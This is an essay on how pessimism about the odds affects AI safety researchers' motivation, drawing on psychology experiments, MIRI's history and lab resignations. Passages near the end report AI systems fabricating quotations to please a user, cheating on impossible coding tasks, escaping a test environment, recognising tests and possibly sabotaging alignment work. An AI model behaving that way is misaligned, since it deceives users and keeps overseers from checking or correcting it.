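*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites three meta-analyses in support of telling people how they can cope with a threat. It contrasts the broad agreement on this with the controversy over whether frightening people works. *The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy* cites another meta-analysis, which found that fear appeals based on Witte's model had positive effects on health behaviour.

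These findings suggest that efficacy beliefs matter, but they don't establish that fear reduces action when people lack those beliefs. Testing that would require an experiment that combines weak and strong threats with weak and strong remedies. If a strong remedy adds the same amount of action at every level of threat, frightening people still helps when the remedy is weak. Alarming news about AI would drive people away only if, with a weak remedy, a strong threat led to less action than a weak one.

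Fear may also lead to action less directly than these theories assume. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 1990 to 2011, describes earlier findings as contradictory. Following the psychologist Roy Baumeister, it suggests that people may learn from fear afterwards rather than act on it at once. For example, a driver who frightens himself by overtaking near a bend may learn not to do it again.

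Health campaigns also usually offer a remedy that protects the person who uses it, such as a vaccine. One researcher's work on existential risk has only a tiny chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and almost all of the benefit would go to other people. Experiments on charity are closer to her situation.

### People who cannot be helped

Help can seem pointless even when it works. *Pseudoinefficacy* (Västfjäll, Slovic and Mayorga, 2015) describes earlier research on sending clean water to a refugee camp. The water would save 4,500 lives in either case, but people were less willing to send it when the camp held 250,000 people than when it held 11,000. The researcher in the first section who saves 80,000 lives in expectation may likewise find her work pointless because she will probably fail to save eight billion people.

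Västfjäll and colleagues tested whether thinking about people out of reach discourages helping even when only a few people are involved. They gave 94 Swedish students 70 kronor for completing a survey, then showed them an appeal from Save the Children. Some read about one hungry child, Rokia or Moussa. Others read about both and learned that their money would go to only one of them. Students who saw one child gave an average of 26.5 kronor, and those who saw two gave 20.2, about a quarter less. Their ratings of how likely the money was to make a real difference fell from 2.4 to 2.1 on a five-point scale, but that drop could have been due to chance. The paper's discussion calls the donations hypothetical, although its procedure had students put coins in an envelope.

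The later experiments measured "warm glow", the good feeling people expect to get from helping. In one, 543 Americans imagined donating to help one or two children and rated their warm glow out of 100. The table shows the averages for the first situation each person saw.

| Children they could help | Children they could not help | Warm glow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 54.9 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.8 |
| 1 | 6 | 47.1 |
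| 2 | 0 | 55.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 60.4 |

The increase in the last row was not statistically significant. When the same people rated all five situations, the rating was slightly lower with a third child they couldn't help (51.4) than without one (53.7).

The last two experiments make the result less relevant to beliefs about the odds. When Västfjäll and colleagues replaced the six children who couldn't be helped with six neutral shapes, warm glow stayed about the same as for a single child. When they used six unpleasant pictures unrelated to children, including one of a shark, warm glow fell about as much as it had with the children. Nobody can have concluded from those pictures that their donation would achieve less. Instead, the bad feelings from the pictures seem to have reduced the good feelings from donating.

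A researcher might therefore find the work less rewarding when she thinks about everyone she will probably fail to save, even if she calculates her contribution correctly. But only the first experiment measured donations, and according to the paper, the link between warm glow and giving is not entirely clear. Bad feelings such as guilt can also motivate people to help.

People judge the refugee camp differently when they compare options side by side, because they then give more weight to the number of lives saved than to the proportion. A researcher who writes down the expected benefits of two careers makes the same kind of comparison, but it may not keep her from feeling discouraged. In two further experiments, people rated several situations one after another and still expected less warm glow from helping one child when they saw another child they couldn't help.

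### The doom message in 63 countries

Climate campaigners have long disagreed about whether frightening messages make people act or give up. The climate scientist Michael Mann has warned that "doomerism" demoralises the public. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven messages on 59,440 people in 63 countries, with a control group that read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One, a doom message, told readers that climate change was happening much faster than scientists had thought, and that anyone who worried mainly about polar bears and rising seas was "barely scratching the surface" of the terrors to come.

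Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about meat and carbon emissions on social media. Finally, they could get real trees planted by doing a dull task. Each page showed 60 numbers, and they had to pick out those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight, and participants could stop at any time.

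| Outcome | Effect of the doom message |
|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | No effect |
| Support for climate policies | No effect overall, but a fall among people with low initial belief |
| Willingness to share the fact | 12.1% higher (94% credible range 9.8 to 14.6) |
| Trees planted | Fewer |

Across all groups, people completed an average of 5.2 pages, and about half completed all eight. The paper's main text gives the direction of the doom message's effect on tree planting but not its size.

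People who read the doom message were more willing to do something that takes a few seconds, but less willing to do something tedious. At first sight, this is what we would expect if despair reduces effort. In Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here’s How to Stimulate Climate Action*, members of the research team suggested that individual action might seem futile when the stakes are enormous.

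Vlasceanu and colleagues offer futility as only one possible explanation. The doom message described the threat at length but did not say that action was useless, so we don't know whether it changed how effective people thought action would be. The messages that reduced tree planting also took the longest to complete, so participants who had set aside 15 minutes for the survey may have had less time left for the trees. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, while five other messages now appeared to increase planting.

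Messages that were more hopeful also reduced planting. One invited people to join their compatriots in cutting emissions, and another asked them to write to a child about what they were doing for the planet. Neither seems likely to cause more despair than the page of Dickens that the control group read.

The experiment also included a message meant to raise efficacy beliefs. It told participants that there was still "a window of opportunity" and described cases where people had solved global problems together, such as the recovery of the ozone layer. The message increased support for climate policies among people with moderate to high initial belief, but it didn't increase tree planting. Five other messages appeared to increase tree planting after the adjustment for time, but this one didn't. If low efficacy beliefs were the main obstacle to effort, the message should have increased tree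 planting.

Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues (2025) tested the same eleven messages in *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation*, using a task that kept time constant. Participants chose between resting for ten seconds and spending ten seconds clicking boxes on a screen, at 50% to 95% of their own top speed. Clicking earned more money for charity. The money went to a climate charity in half of the trials and a food charity in the other half, so the researchers could separate concern for the climate from general willingness to work.

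Two messages consistently increased effort for the climate, but the doom message did not. One presented climate action as patriotic and as a way to protect people's way of life. The other described recent disasters in the participant's region and asked how climate change would affect their family and friends. This second message had appeared to reduce tree planting in the 63-country experiment. A frightening message can therefore increase effort when it doesn't take time away from the task.

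Cutler and colleagues, however, analysed only 3,055 of the 5,866 eligible participants who reached the clicking task. They dropped 1,924 for missing more than a fifth of the trials. This is reasonable in a study of how people weigh effort against reward, but some of those people may have stopped trying, and an experiment on despair would need to keep them.

In a related study that Vlasceanu and colleagues describe, academics and members of the public predicted how the messages would affect Americans. Neither group predicted the effects on behaviour more accurately than simple rules did, such as assuming no effect. This is a reason to be cautious about confident claims that despair makes people give up or that alarm makes them do more.

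### Hopelessness and action

None of these climate experiments varied only the odds of success. Some studies instead measure hopelessness and compare people who feel more or less of it. *Motivated by worry, burdened by hopelessness* (Saalwirth, 2026) surveyed 339 people in Germany and then another 313. People who felt more hopeless about the environment were less satisfied with their lives, but they did about as much for the environment as anyone else. People who worried more about the environment did more for it.

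In *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, Gradidge, Harvey and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 418 British participants in the 63-country project. Neither helplessness nor dread predicted how many trees participants planted. But those who felt more dread supported climate policies less, while those who felt more fear supported them more. Gradidge and colleagues suggest that dread may be fear so intense that it reduces motivation. However, they asked about emotions in general, at the end of the survey, so some participants may have felt helpless about something other than climate change, such as their rent.

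Neither study can show causation. Activists might become hopeless because they have tried and failed, which would hide any tendency of hopeless people to do less. A randomised trial with 932 adolescents, *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, comes closer to changing hope directly. Participants given a positive message became more hopeful on six of eleven questions, while the control group did so on two and those given a negative message on none. The differences on individual questions about their intended actions were not statistically significant.

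People can also work just as hard for a cause when they believe less in its premise. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, reanalysed data from 60 countries. In the control group, conservatives scored 74 out of 100 for belief in climate change and liberals 81, yet both planted about five trees. The study measured belief in the danger rather than in the remedy, but here too people's effort didn't follow their stated beliefs.

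### From a short task to a career

Atkinson meant his formula for an ideal case in which a person's only reason for doing a task is the satisfaction of achieving something. A researcher also works for her salary and the good opinion of her colleagues, and she may think of herself as someone who works on AI safety, an identity she would lose by leaving. None of these reasons depends directly on the field's chance of success, so the odds should affect her less than they affect a student competing for a small prize.

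A career also contains many smaller goals with much better odds. The Personality Project slides describe how Raynor extended Atkinson's model to tasks that depend on one another. In their example, a psychology student has a 90% chance of passing each of twelve stages, from her first course to a full professorship, so her chance of completing them all is about 28%. Raynor added up the pull of every stage that depends on the current one. If M is 1 and she has no fear of failure, the first course has a pull of 0.09 by itself, but the twelve stages together have a pull of about 2.5.

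On this model, if an alignment researcher thinks the field has a 1% chance of success, that final goal adds only about 0.01 to her motivation. But she may also hope to publish a paper and win a permanent job, and each of these goals can add as much as 0.25. If her estimate of the field's chance falls from 10% to 1%, she loses 0.08 from a total that may be several times larger, so she could keep working happily for years on a problem she expects nobody to solve. The smaller goals would motivate her just as much if her papers did nothing to reduce the risk, so her motivation is not evidence that the work is useful.

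For somebody who fears failure more than she wants to achieve, each additional stage in Raynor's sum is instead another reason to avoid the career, and only an outside reward such as pay or approval keeps her in it. Two researchers with the same estimate of the odds could therefore react to bad news in opposite ways.

People also have much less to lose by quitting an experiment. Participants in the tree-planting task could stop at any point without penalty, while a researcher who leaves her field may lose years of training. Stopping the task early is probably closer to working less hard than to resigning. The difference matters because a researcher who becomes 5% less productive still makes about 95% of her contribution, but she makes none if she leaves. Someone choosing her first job has less to lose, so the experiments may be a better guide to how low odds affect newcomers.

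The experiments could also understate the effect of low odds. Participants in the 63-country study read a frightening message once, for a few minutes, about a problem that most of them didn't work on. A researcher may read bleak forecasts every week for years, and her own failed projects give her better evidence about the odds than a message would. She might get used to the bad news, or her discouragement might build up. A 15-minute experiment can't show which happens.

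## One institute's record: MIRI from 2017 to 2026

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has worked with low odds of success for more than a decade, far longer than any experiment on motivation lasts. It has also published its reasons for switching from one kind of work to another. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, originally to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment.

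MIRI's leaders were pessimistic long before they moved away from research. In 2014, the Financial Times paraphrased Nate Soares, who later became MIRI's executive director, as seeing only a 5% chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. His estimate rose and then fell again. MIRI still spent most of the following decade on technical work, so low odds alone were evidently not enough to make its leaders stop.

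### The research that "largely failed"

In 2017, MIRI began new projects that, according to its summary of the year, relied much more on hands-on programming. Soares hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent (the gradual adjustment that trains today's neural networks) that would make a system's reasoning transparent and its goals easier to control. MIRI kept most of this work secret by default.

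In December 2019, MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He didn't know whether the researchers had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong.

Soares gave the deadline as part of the reason. He thought that if alignment work is going slowly enough, researchers are "better off giving up and pivoting" to something with a real chance of being ready before the first human-level AI systems, so a project can be worth abandoning even if it makes progress every year. Soares and others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory and thought somebody might rescue the projects, but attempting a rescue would leave them less time to look for a better plan.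 Some staff left, some stayed to attempt the rescue, and others moved to new experiments.

Lack of money doesn't explain the decision. Donors gave MIRI about $6.4 million in 2020, and it spent more that year than in any other between 2019 and 2024. Its leaders had no better project ready when they cut back, and they spent the next two years looking for one. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* says the institute was looking for approaches with "better odds", but its leaders were also pessimistic about most of what other alignment researchers were doing.

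A MIRI employee later called the research push of 2020 and 2021 "absolutely the right bet", although it produced essentially nothing. He could be right, since a good bet can still fail. He also thought MIRI estimated its own projects' chances of success fairly accurately, but outsiders can't easily check this because so much of the work was secret.

### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022, Yudkowsky published a post announcing a new MIRI strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that people should instead help humanity die with slightly more dignity.

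The post was partly meant to solve a motivation problem. Yudkowsky wrote that when the odds are so low, doubling humanity's chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%", and that people find it hard to keep working for that. He suggested they measure their progress in dignity instead, which he defined as humanity's log odds of survival, the scale on which the logistic success curve is a straight line. A project that raises the chance from one in a million to two in a million then earns one "bit" of dignity, as does one that raises it from 0.1% to 0.2%.

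There is a good argument for this way of counting. Suppose that humanity has a 0.1% chance of survival and that ten projects each double the odds. Together they raise the chance to just over 50%. The first project adds only 0.1 percentage points and the last adds about 17, but this difference comes entirely from their order. Removing any one of them would lower the final chance to 34%. A researcher whose work seems to achieve nothing may therefore be contributing one of these ten projects.

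Yudkowsky told readers not to count on this. He expected a handful of projects to add a few bits each, and further bad news to worsen the outlook. If he is right, the score is a poor guide to whether someone should stay in the field, because a bit gained when the chance of survival is 0.1% saves far fewer lives in expectation than a bit gained when it is 50%. The score is more useful to someone who has already decided to stay. It ranks projects on the same risk in the same order as probability does, and four bits and three bits may be easier to compare than two probabilities that both look like zero.

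He decided how hard to work without using the score. He wrote that he had fought hardest when the chance of survival seemed around 50%, where the logistic curve is steepest, and that he had partly burned himself out. He was now taking some time off and "trying a little less hard". Working less as the odds fall below 50% is the right choice under the logistic model, and few other researchers have linked their own effort to the odds so explicitly. But he was also tired, and he had never intended to keep up that pace forever. Atkinson's theory also predicts that motivation peaks at even odds, so we can't tell how much of the change came from calculation and how much from mood.

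Yudkowsky did not regret MIRI's unsuccessful research. Nobody could be sure beforehand that the problems were too hard, and he thought it would have been much sadder for humanity to die without finding out whether a serious effort would have been enough.

### Planning for worlds that can be saved

A pessimist may decide that she might as well assume her scheme will work, since everyone will die whatever she does if it can't. Yudkowsky rejects this reasoning, although it looks like a sound argument from expected value, because her scheme does good only if it succeeds.

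He says that people rarely stop at one convenient assumption. They come across another unpleasant fact, decide that they are doomed if it is true, and assume it away as well. Someone who makes four such assumptions, probably without keeping count, each with a one in ten chance of being right, is planning for a world with a probability of one in 10,000. He writes that if expected value ever justified betting everything on an improbable assumption, it could do so only once.

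His main objection is that survival is more likely to come from an opportunity nobody foresaw. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 2% chance of such an opportunity. A team that has learned to run large experiments and kept an accurate picture of the situation might be 5 percentage points more likely to make use of it. Preparing that team would then add one in 1,000 to humanity's chance of survival. The scheme that depends on four assumptions would add at most one in 10,000, even if it were certain to save everyone when all four hold.

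Yudkowsky also thinks plans in an untested field are much less likely to work than they seem. He would give perhaps a 50% chance to a plan that looked certain to work even to him, and no chance to one that looked 40% likely. Surprises usually make things worse, as when an engineer misunderstands something about a rocket and it explodes. Desperate schemes can also do harm or use up resources that more realistic work needs.

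This only seems to conflict with Forethought's advice to plan as though the other factors in humanity's survival will turn out well. An alignment researcher can safely assume that no pandemic will kill everyone first, because if one does, all her possible projects are equally worthless. But if she assumes that her favourite theory of neural networks is correct and it turns out to be wrong, she may have passed over a project that would have helped.

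Yudkowsky applied similar reasoning to ethics. People who believe the world is about to end may feel entitled to lie or do something extreme. He expected such acts to fail, and thought lying would destroy the trust people would need if a real opportunity appeared.

### Which parts were a joke

The post ends with a question about whether it is all an April Fool's joke, and Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!" Many readers were unsure how seriously to take the rest. A MIRI colleague then wrote a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. The title and that answer were jokes. Yudkowsky meant the rest, although he used "0%" loosely.

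MIRI had not adopted "Death with Dignity" as its strategy or given up on reducing the risk, and it didn't require its researchers to think in those terms. Its researchers also didn't all share their leaders' pessimism. Five of them had answered a survey the year before, putting the existential risk from AI at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five people may not represent the whole staff, but three of them gave humanity at least a 30% chance of avoiding existential catastrophe from AI. At those odds, extra effort has over 80% of its maximum effect on the logistic curve.

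### Playing to your outs

Some readers disliked the idea of dignity itself. One wrote that making it the goal felt like giving up, and that they would not fight nearly as hard for it. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), Jeffrey Ladish accepted for the sake of argument that humanity was probably doomed and that people should maximise the log odds of survival. But the phrase "die with dignity" made him think of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting.

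Ladish preferred an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind will almost certainly lose if she only tries to limit the damage. She should work out which cards, called "outs", could still win her the game, and play so that she wins if she draws one. Ladish thought that he and Yudkowsky were recommending the same strategy with different mindsets. Like Yudkowsky, he warned against betting on something improbable because it is comforting, but he thought it reasonable to work on something that any successful plan would need, even if the rest of the plan will probably never come together.

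Commenters objected that humanity, unlike a card player, can't work out what its outs are, so people would play to the ones they happened to think of and might ruin others they had missed. Someone who assumes that nobody will find a better answer may talk herself into a harmful plan to buy time. One commenter pointed out that the situation may be less bad than it looks, in which case ordinary good play is better than a gamble. Another expected that a hundred people playing to their own outs would often undermine one another's efforts. Ladish admitted that he didn't know of any outs, and said he was working on things they might require.

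Ladish worried more that people would stop making plans. The day before, a leading alignment researcher had told him that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failure had damaged their motivation. This is one of the few explicit reports of pessimism discouraging somebody in the field, although it is second-hand and Ladish didn't know how large the effect was. Another reader, by contrast, decided to try to solve alignment themselves because the post had helped convince them that the experts had no solution.

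### Advice for people who expect to fail

In a related discussion, a commenter considered how low humanity's odds of survival would have to be before people should give up. They wrote that if hard work could raise the odds only from one in 10^(10^100) to five in 10^(10^100), it would obviously not be worth doing, and people might as well spend their last years playing sudoku and watching television. But they thought a chance of one in 100, which they chose only as an example of very dire odds, was far too high to give up on.

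The comment was about humanity as a whole, but the earlier calculations for an individual researcher lead to the same conclusion. At one in 100, she should stay even if she counts only people alive now, as long as her contribution is as large as those examples assume.

Another essay separated three things that usually go together: expecting a plan to work, feeling good about it, and putting in effort. In its example, Bob and Carol both work hard on plans they give less than a 10% chance of success. Bob is proud of himself and his colleagues for taking on such a hard problem, while Carol feels frustrated and hopeless. According to the essay, people thought MIRI had given up because its leaders sounded like Carol, although the institute was still doing research and training newcomers.

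One reader of that essay recommended ranking the options, choosing the best one, and not reconsidering its chance of success until major new evidence arrives. This could spare a researcher a lot of distress, but somebody has to watch for the evidence. MIRI's leaders dropped their main research programme because they kept comparing its progress with the time they thought was left.

Other researchers complained that Yudkowsky had dismissed nearly every approach to alignment without saying what they should do instead. The colleague who had written the clarification suggested that they try new approaches, find ways to understand what current AI models are doing, recruit people from fields such as physics, and build teams that could take advantage of a surprise. He also wanted more research that was unlikely to succeed but would help a lot if it did. He thought most alignment researchers were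 instead choosing work that was more likely to succeed but could help only if the problem was easier than MIRI expected.

### Policy was unlikely to work too

In January 2024, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better. Bourgon wrote that efforts to achieve this "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to succeed.

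Until shortly before then, MIRI had ranked the two in the opposite order. In a 2022 essay on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky argued that restraint by the leading AI companies would only delay the catastrophe unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. In "Death with Dignity", he had predicted that nobody would listen to people who understood the danger.

In 2023, the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some people at MIRI more than they had expected, which made them think it even less likely that researchers would solve alignment in time. Meanwhile, the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs in *Time*, and his article was the magazine's most visited web page for a week. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* describes the institute as more pessimistic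 about alignment and "more hopeful (relatively speaking)" about an international agreement. Yudkowsky's pessimism in 2022 about how people would react was therefore at least partly wrong, though nobody yet knows whether their reaction will lead to a treaty.

MIRI's reason for thinking success unlikely also helps explain why it turned to policy. In the same 2022 essay, Yudkowsky says that human science could solve alignment in 100 years with unlimited retries. He is pessimistic because he thinks researchers have little time and their first serious failure would kill everyone. A treaty would give them more time, though it would not make that failure survivable.

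The Cotton-Barratt model shows how valuable extra time could be. Suppose a treaty would let the field complete 10,000 researcher-years of work by the deadline instead of 1,100, raising the chance of success from 1.4% to 33%, as in the earlier table. One more year of research without a treaty adds 132 in a million to the chance of success. A year of campaigning adds more if it raises the chance of a treaty by at least one in 2,400. That is a large effect for one person's year of work, but campaigning could achieve it even if the treaty remained very unlikely.

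One MIRI staff member disagreed with the new priorities and added a dissent to Bourgon's announcement, arguing that a push for regulation could help in the short term but that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. This argument applies the idea of personal fit to an organisation. Even if policy is more promising overall, an institute that has hired people for their technical ability may achieve more by continuing with research.

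A reader of the announcement feared that MIRI would have little political influence but would discourage people from technical work. Its pessimism could then make success even less likely, because fewer people would be working on the problem. MIRI's staff had not told others to stop. In 2022, one of them wrote that trying to solve alignment directly was still the most useful thing the world could do, and that hundreds of people should try hundreds of approaches. But a newcomer who hears that one of the oldest alignment institutes has moved most of its effort elsewhere may not read the qualifications. Nobody in the discussion had figures on how many people the announcement discouraged.

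### What became of the researchers

At the end of June 2024, MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team, which worked on the basic theory of how intelligent systems reason and make decisions. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about this work producing significant results in time. Senior staff had considered changing the team's focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided against both. In the comments on MIRI's newsletter, an employee said the leadership did not have enough "aggregate hope" in the research to keep supporting it, though he was glad the research existed.

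The researchers themselves had not given up. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that he had been out of a job for just over a month and hadn't found funding. He asked readers to support his research through small donations. He had spent much of his research time in the first half of the year dealing with MIRI's decision and later applying for grants and jobs. Supporters set up an organisation to help several former members of the team, but it raised only small amounts of money.

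These researchers lost their jobs because their employer thought the work was unlikely to succeed in time. A survey of their own estimates of the odds would not show why they left. It could also misclassify them, because the institute was switching to another approach to the same risk, while its former staff were trying to continue the old one and might have had to leave the field if they couldn't find funding.

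One commenter asked why MIRI would campaign for a pause but stop funding research that could make use of it. If the campaign succeeds, alignment researchers will have more time, and work that was too slow before may become worthwhile. The employee replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. Soares and Yudkowsky also thought people should first use the time to find ways to enhance human intelligence, and leave alignment to their smarter successors. Another commenter had drafted an open letter against dropping the team, but decided after talking to its members that they would be better off with an institution of their own than inside one that had little hope for their work.

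The new strategy made MIRI's funding uncertain. In December 2024, MIRI had enough reserves for just over two years but didn't know how many of its earlier funders would pay for policy work. It warned that it would have to change its plans drastically if support proved harder to find. It nevertheless spent about $7.1 million in 2025, close to what it had spent at the height of its research programme. That year Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which became a New York Times bestseller. MIRI reported that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but added that it was too early to judge its effect confidently.

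An outside summary of *MIRI Newsletter 125* (2026) reports that MIRI's communications team had grown from five people to thirteen. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and reported that MIRI's Technical Governance Team had six papers at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. *Technical AI Governance research at MIRI* invited applications for a 2026 fellowship with the same team, which studies, for example, how countries could check that others were keeping an agreement to halt AI development. At the end of 2025, MIRI was still doing a small amount of its own alignment research.

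## Researchers who left, and a foundation that withdrew

MIRI's leaders dropped most of their research because they thought it would not succeed in time. People who have publicly explained why they left a job in AI mostly give other reasons. In the best-known recent cases, they cited their employer's priorities, the race between companies, or a poor match with their values, and one man left because he thought the problem was nearly solved.

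### Leaving a company

Jan Leike's resignation in May 2024 is the best known of that year's safety resignations from OpenAI. He had worked on its Superalignment team, which OpenAI later dissolved. In a resignation post quoted by The American Bazaar, he wrote that he and OpenAI's leaders had long disagreed about the company's "core priorities". He stayed in the field and went on to lead safety research at Anthropic.

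Leike's reason for leaving still relates to the odds of success, because safety research helps only if a company uses it. Suppose a researcher thinks her method has a 50% chance of working, but that her employer has only a 10% chance of adopting it. Her work then has a 5% chance of making a difference. If a competitor has a 50% chance of adopting it, moving there raises her chance to 25%, even though the technical problem is just as hard.

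Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025 with a similar complaint. According to The American Bazaar, he reportedly told colleagues he was frustrated that the company had become more hesitant to publish research critical of AI use. He was an economic researcher, so his case is weak evidence about work on existential risk, but he too had doubts about what his employer would do with the results.

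Mrinank Sharma's departure is harder to classify. He led Anthropic's safeguards research team until 9 February 2026, when he posted a letter saying it was time to move on. *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that he warned of a world in peril from "a whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one, and wanted work that better reflected his values. He was considering a degree in poetry. Business Today (2026) quotes him as writing that humanity's wisdom "must grow in equal measure" to its power. Perhaps he thought wisdom was scarcer than technical research. But he gave no estimate of the odds and didn't call his old work useless, so his case comes closest to leaving for a route that was better for him.

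Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 drew far more attention. His announcement on X had over 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026). He wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before the end of the decade, and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he was leaving the industry.

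Coxon wasn't a safety researcher, though. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires its general abilities from huge amounts of text. If he is right about the danger, his work probably added to it. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors, but he feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He also thought AI models were becoming harder to monitor.

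The day after Coxon's post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" find one. The two men describe much the same risk, so their view of the odds can't explain why Coxon left and Hubinger stayed. Their jobs may explain part of it. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone has a reason to stop making models more capable, but an alignment researcher who thinks so has a reason to continue.

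Forlini complained that Coxon never said what anybody should do about the danger. Coxon's post therefore gave readers a frightening threat without a remedy, and according to Witte's model of fear appeals, this leads people to reject the message. Other employees with similar worries proposed a remedy without resigning. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 people at leading AI companies wrote an open letter urging the US government to back tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders signed it.

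### Leaving because the problem looks nearly solved

Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he was optimistic about alignment. He told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn't solved*, that there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work because he expected current methods to be enough. He had previously worked at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, two alignment organisations.

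He set out the argument in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, where he described himself as "fairly convinced". Language models learn from human writing, he argued, so they have a good grasp of human values before anyone tries to align them. He added that progress is gradual, so developers can correct their mistakes, and each well-behaved model can help people supervise the next, slightly more capable one. He cited an experiment in which researchers trained a model against a lie detector and cut its rate of lying from 25% to 5%. He pointed out that models write out much of their reasoning, and that nobody had caught one planning to take over the world.

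Readers offered counterexamples. One said he had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a PDF and it invented some, seemingly to please him. Another cited Anthropic's tests, in which a model cheated on 35% of impossible programming tasks despite instructions to report the problem instead. Garriga-Alonso tried the PDF himself, got a milder version of the same behaviour, and said it changed his mind a little.

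He left because he thought his marginal contribution was small. In a later exchange with a researcher at Anthropic, he wrote that alignment was on track partly because Anthropic was doing it so well. He thought Anthropic should continue and everyone else should find something different to do, but that the situation would be terrible if every alignment researcher quit at once. These views are consistent if returns to extra effort diminish quickly, but they require him to know roughly how much effort is enough. If many researchers outside the big companies found the argument convincing, total effort could fall below that level.

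Like a pessimist, he has more reason to stay if he is only fairly sure of his best guess than if he is certain of it. Suppose he were 80% sure that the chance of success is 99%, and thought it might otherwise be 50%. On the logistic curve, extra effort would be worth about six times as much as if he were certain of the 99%, and nearly all of that value would come from the 20% chance that the true figure is 50%.

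He remained interested in the future of humanity. He proposed to work next on problems including animal suffering, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, and preventing anyone from seizing permanent power. Bioterrorism and a permanent seizure of power could be existential risks in Bostrom's sense, so part of his effort may have gone to other existential risks.

David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, became more optimistic without resigning. In January 2026 he lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even if researchers make no further progress on alignment. If he is right, future alignment work can reduce the risk by at most 5 to 8 percentage points. Divided among 1,000 careers, that is an average reduction of at most 50 to 80 in a million per career. This upper limit is higher than the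 earlier models' estimates of 10 to 49 in a million, so the work could still be well worth doing.

Several researchers told Transformer that the hard part of alignment hasn't begun yet. Leike said they were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because current models aren't really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many methods to break down once models are far more capable than people. He also thinks the existential risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try, and that political will and heavy investment in safety could bring it down to 7%. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks safe AI is possible but won't happen without regulation.

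The Anthropic researcher who had answered Garriga-Alonso agreed that current models were quite well aligned. His main worry was that a misaligned model might secretly sabotage the research meant to align its successor. He wrote that staff at Anthropic still relied on checking models' behaviour directly, which becomes harder when the model is smarter than the people checking it.

Some later events favour the sceptics. Fortune reports that the employees' letter of July 2026 followed the reported escape of two OpenAI models from a closed testing environment, and Coxon says that models now routinely recognise when they are being tested. Neither report shows a model trying to take over the world, but a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, which weakens any argument for optimism based on good behaviour in tests.

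### Expecting failure and staying

*A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* is a first-person account by someone who expects catastrophe and has decided to keep going. The writer compares humanity to a patient with a terminal illness and no known treatment, and guesses there might be a 3% or 5% chance of getting lucky. The writer doesn't feel that "a good person quits at this point and retires to the countryside", because nobody can be certain enough of failure and so much depends on the outcome. The writer wants to be in a position to help if something unexpected goes right.

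The writer does work less hard than they otherwise might. At the bottom of the "S-curve of hope", they write, it makes less sense to give up so much of the present. They borrow the idea of a bargain between versions of oneself in different possible worlds, where each version works hardest if its effort achieves most and otherwise spends more time on hobbies. On the logistic curve, effort has 12–19% of its maximum effect when the chance of success is 3–5%, so this is a reasonable policy for someone who can't work at full strength forever. Yudkowsky reached a similar conclusion about his own effort.

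The essay also suggests that despair can cause low estimates of success as well as result from them. Depression makes every prediction bleaker. The writer also feels tempted to raise their estimate of doom, because certainty is easier to live with than doubt and bad news hurts less when a person has already given up hope. If this is common, some people who leave because the odds look hopeless may see them that way because they were already exhausted.

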